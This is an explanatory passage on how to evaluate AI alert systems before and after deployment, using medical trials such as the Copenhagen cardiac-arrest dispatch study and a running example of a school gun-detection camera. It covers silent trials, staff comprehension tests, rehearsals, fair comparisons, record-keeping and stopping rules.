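In silent running, the system works on live data at the site, but the people who would normally respond don't see its alerts. Each site needs its own test because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that at first hid an AI's output from radiologists, then used the results to choose the AI's settings and prepare a safety case.

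A silent trial is informative only if someone finds out what happened in each case. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 of these trials and found that nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the system's output against the facts at the site.

Suppose 136 of the first 200 alerts that pass the reviewer prove to be real, or 68%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 61.5% and 74.5%. That whole range is above the 49.5% threshold for an armed response. If the school splits the 200 alerts evenly among four confidence levels, a level with the same 68% rate has a margin of 13 points. The site in the running example would reach 200 alerts in 16 days, but a longer run could be worthwhile because 16 days in June would include few umbrellas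 or winter coats.

A school can't leave a real gun unreported during a test, so someone with the authority to call the police has to see the flags, even if the usual recipients do not. Where real guns are rare, the school can also have staff carry replicas past the cameras when the building is empty.

A silent test hides alerts from responders, but the people whose data the system analyses should still be told about it. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes how Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical emergency calls for more than two years without telling the public.

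### Ask people what the alert means

A comprehension test needs only the draft alert and some of the people who will receive it. Each person sees the alert for as long as they would in practice. The tester takes it away and asks what they would do first, how likely they think it is that there is a gun, who has checked the image, and what they would do at 10:55. The question about action should come first, because asking people for a probability makes them think about the odds more than they might in a school corridor.

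Comparing the answers shows what to fix. A safety assistant who remembers "4.5% chance" but would ignore the alert needs a clearer instruction or the threshold for acting. An officer who would confirm before acting but thinks the chance of a gun is 95% has understood the instruction but not the uncertainty, and may mistake a dark phone for a gun.

Twenty people are enough to reveal most common misreadings. If one reader in ten misunderstands a line, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty will (1 − 0.9²⁰). Twenty is too few to estimate how common the misreading is, but the designer only needs to know which lines to rewrite.

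The people who will act on an alert can also help improve it before it is tested. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) designed the alerts in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* with the neurologists who would receive them. The neurologists asked for a better way to record their assessments, so the team built a form for this.

### Rehearse with true and false alerts

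When people are busy, they may respond to an alert differently from how they said they would. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), volunteers had to keep a tracking task under control while an imperfect detector helped them look for threats in images. Schuler recorded separately how often they obeyed the detector and how often they checked it. The volunteers gave up some accuracy in finding threats to do better at tracking. A rehearsal should therefore include the staff's usual work, and record how often they check the alert separately from how often they obey it.

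The mix of true and false alerts matters because, as Schuler found, people adapt to it. If half the planted alerts are real, staff will learn to treat alerts as 50% likely to be right. A session with 25 reviewed alerts should include 17 real ones. For unreviewed alerts, a realistic mix would be nine real ones in 200, so the school would have to spread the 200 alerts over several weeks.

The rehearsal should also include problems that have caused trouble before. A cancellation could arrive while someone is zooming in on the image, or an update could arrive before the first alert. Someone could carry a replica gun past a camera that doesn't detect it, to see whether staff still react. Planted alerts must not reach armed police on duty. Hawaii's false missile warning began as a drill, so the school should rehearse on a separate system and test police officers at a training site.

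A perfect result in a short rehearsal is only weak evidence that a reviewer rarely makes mistakes. A reviewer who correctly rejects all 30 planted false alerts could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. In the running example, that rate would let through about 20 false alerts a day instead of four, and only 30% of the alerts that reached the safety lead would be right.

### The Copenhagen trial

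Accuracy in a silent test does not guarantee that alerts will help. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analyzed the audio of calls to Copenhagen's emergency service. Each second, the software recalculated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. It showed the dispatcher an alert for a random half of the calls it flagged, and recorded but hid the alert for the rest.

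As in an earlier study, the software caught a larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, 85.0% compared with 77.5% across the 169,049 calls it processed. But showing dispatchers the alerts did not significantly increase the share they recognised. Among calls that the software had flagged and a national registry confirmed as arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, and they were no faster with it.

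One reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers working alone missed only 9.5% of the arrests that the software flagged. The calls that were easy for the software were mostly easy for dispatchers too. The margin of error on the 2.6-point difference is about four points, so the alerts may have prevented many of the remaining misses or none.

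Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts. Only 17.8% were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software did not explain its predictions. In 22 calls, dispatchers failed to recognise a cardiac arrest although a correct alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that the software needed to raise fewer false alarms.

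Obeying every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more emergency dispatches, or 28 for each extra arrest. That could be worthwhile, since a patient whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. But the researchers could not measure how many needless dispatches the alerts actually caused, because they excluded false alerts from the comparison.

Another problem, which an ordinary accuracy test might miss, was that the servers were too small and a quarter of all calls went unanalysed. When no alert appeared, dispatchers could not tell whether the software had found nothing or was not working. A live system should show when it is offline.

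Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but the evidence about dispatchers has grown slowly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review from July 2026, found only three studies of AI for recognising cardiac arrest or starting the emergency response. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, though this figure includes AI for routine tasks such as transcribing calls.

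### Trials that measured action or outcome

More recent trials show that an alert can change what people do. Walsh and colleagues used a model to find neurology patients at raised risk of a suicide attempt. Doctors and other staff saw a pop-up in a random half of the encounters, and in the rest they saw only a small icon in the patient's record. They decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% with the icon. However, only about half of the decisions made in response to the pop-up were followed by a documented assessment. A hospital that counted only decisions would therefore have overestimated how much the alert changed care.

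Staff can also like an alert that doesn't change the result. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) introduced alerts at four children's emergency departments at different times. Within an hour of suspecting sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and fluids to 39.0% of children with the alerts in place and 38.9% without. Staff still found the alerts valuable and unobtrusive. Because the hour began when staff suspected sepsis, this measure would not show whether the alerts made them suspect it sooner. But earlier suspicion should have reduced shock, and the trial found no reduction.

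Some alerts have improved outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 patients in which an AI read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the AI had classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, sepsis alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%.

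Across hospital systems, the results are too imprecise to show whether alerts help overall. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomized trials. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times as high as with standard care, but the range was 0.61 to 2.31, which allows for a large benefit or serious harm. The reviewers suggest that results may depend on the model, how an alert reaches staff and what happens next. An alert that automatically calls the response team removes a step between the alert and the response. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which such alerts were linked to fewer deaths, although that link alone does not prove the alerts were the cause.

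*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a larger trial of AI alerts at four Korean hospitals. The trial finished recruiting patients in March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

### Choose a fair comparison for the school

A school district could switch the system on at different schools in a random order, as the children's hospitals did. It would be wrong to decide at random whether to tell the police about each probable gun. Every school would eventually get the system, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Starting with the keenest schools would spoil the comparison, because they may also have the best-trained staff.

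The district can also randomize the wording. If staff respond correctly to 80% of alerts now and a new version might raise that to 90%, the district needs about 200 alerts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. It needs more if the same few people answer most of the alerts. Giving each person only one version stops them from applying what they learn from one to the other, which may have happened in the Copenhagen trial.

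If randomizing is impossible, the district can compare cases just above the alert threshold with cases just below it, which should be nearly alike apart from the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a hospital study that made this comparison. An alert that brought a nurse and doctor together reduced the share of patients who needed escalated care by 10.4 percentage points, though this result applies only to patients near the threshold.

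### What to record

The people who run a system and the people who receive its alerts may define success differently. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that hospital administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, while its users wanted it to change patients' care. A log of sent alerts shows only whether the alert worked as designed.

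| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Response rate | Share of alerts that staff checked or acted on, at each confidence level |
| Time to action | Minutes from the image to the alert, and from the alert to the first check |
| Needless actions | Camera checks, lockdowns and armed responses that found no gun, counted separately |
| Misses | Real guns with no alert, and real alerts that nobody acted on |
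| Cancellations seen | Share of recipients who opened the cancellation, and how soon |

Dividing the time in two shows whether the system or the staff caused the delay. The record should also include the slowest responses, since an average of one minute could hide an alert that nobody opened for an hour. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* shows why the staff's response should be recorded. Treatment seemed to come sooner after Korean hospitals introduced the system, though the difference could be due to chance. Because nobody had recorded whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, the study could not show whether the alerts had sped up treatment.

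Yin and colleagues also recommend recording why people did not respond. Reasons such as "I was with another student" and "I knew it was the umbrella stand" call for different remedies. Walsh and colleagues put a comment box in the alert, and staff used it in 7% of encounters. In four of the 40 comments, staff said the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

Some measures are ambiguous. If more patients move to intensive care after a hospital introduces alerts, they may be getting worse or getting help sooner. Yin and colleagues cite a trial in which transfers rose while the risk of death fell. A rise in calls to the police would be equally ambiguous unless the school recorded what the police found.

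### Why the records can mislead

Staff often don't learn whether an alert they ignored was real. Suppose a school receives 200 alerts, of which 136 are real. Staff act on 150 alerts, including 120 real ones, and ignore the other 50, including 16 real ones.

| Method | Apparent share right |
|---|---|
| Count only the alerts that staff acted on | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Count every ignored alert as false | 120 of 200 (60%) |
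| Follow up the ignored alerts too | 136 of 200 (68%) |

If following up all 50 ignored alerts is too much work, the school can check a random sample and scale up the result. It can do the same for alerts that the reviewer rejected. In Copenhagen, this follow-up wasn't needed because the national registry recorded cardiac arrests whether or not dispatchers had heeded the alert. If nobody can establish what happened in some cases, the school should report a range. For example, if 130 alerts were real, 50 were false and 20 are unresolved, between 65% and 75% were right.

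Comparing the outcomes of heeded and ignored alerts doesn't show whether responding helps. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared hospital patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients who got neither response. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But staff chose which patients to reassess or treat, and adjusting for known differences between the groups may not have accounted for all their reasons. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, might also have been counted in the second group.

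Acting on an alert can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose 100 patients get an alert giving a 30% chance of sepsis, and treatment prevents it in half of the 30 who would have developed it. The record shows 15 cases, so the stated risk seems twice as high as it should be. If the hospital then lowers the figure to 15%, doctors may treat fewer patients, and more will develop sepsis. The hospital should compare the original figure with outcomes from the silent period, or use evidence that treatment can't change, such as a blood sample taken before treatment.

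Prevention doesn't explain every missing event. In the trial by Walsh and colleagues, the 294 patients in the icon group had an average predicted risk of 3.3%, which implies about ten suicide attempts within 30 days. The records showed none, even though doctors decided to assess the risk in only 4% of these encounters. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or some patients went elsewhere for treatment and their attempts never reached the hospital's records.

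Cases without an alert need checking too, or the school will learn about misses only when something terrible happens. In the running example, about one in 20,000 unflagged cases involves a real gun, so a reviewer who looked at 1,000 random ones a day would find a missed gun about once every 20 days. Checking many cases just below the threshold and a smaller random sample of the rest is more efficient. Each reviewed case must then be weighted by the number of cases it represents. If the reviewer checks one in 20 of the lowest-scoring cases and finds a gun, the best estimate is that the system missed 20 guns in that group, although a single case makes that figure very uncertain. Incident reports and tests with replicas can provide more evidence about misses.

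### Results that should stop or change the alert

The school should decide before the launch which results would make it act, because afterwards the people who chose the system may find reasons to keep it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found repeated calls for plans to retire AI models but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them. The rules below are therefore suggestions, based on the running example's thresholds.

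| Result | What the school should do |
|---|---|
| Only 12 of 40 reviewed alerts are real (range 18–45%) | Stop recommending armed police and recommend a check |
| 116 of 200 are real (range 51–65%) | Keep the recommendation but change "68%" to "58%" |
| Staff respond alike to 5% and 68% alerts | Rewrite the alert and repeat the comprehension test |
| Staff miss many real alerts but respond well in rehearsals | Reduce the number of alerts or the staff's other work |
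| Police respond to a cancelled alert | Stop forwarding alerts until the school has fixed the fault |
| Staff do no better with the alerts than without | Redesign the alert or withdraw it |

The school should review each result except the cancelled alert only at fixed points, and ask for stronger evidence at early reviews, because a school that checks every day will eventually see a bad run by chance.

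A finding of no benefit also needs a margin of error. The children's emergency departments were still using their sepsis alerts six months after the trial found no benefit. That may have been reasonable, because the alerts were infrequent and the trial was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. A school whose staff spend seven hours a day checking alerts would need much better evidence to justify keeping them.

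A new software version, threshold or set of cameras can make the old record obsolete. The school should then run the new setup silently alongside the old one and record its results separately. A figure such as "218 of the last 320 alerts like this were real" describes only the old setup, and the school can't give one for the new setup until enough of its alerts have known outcomes.
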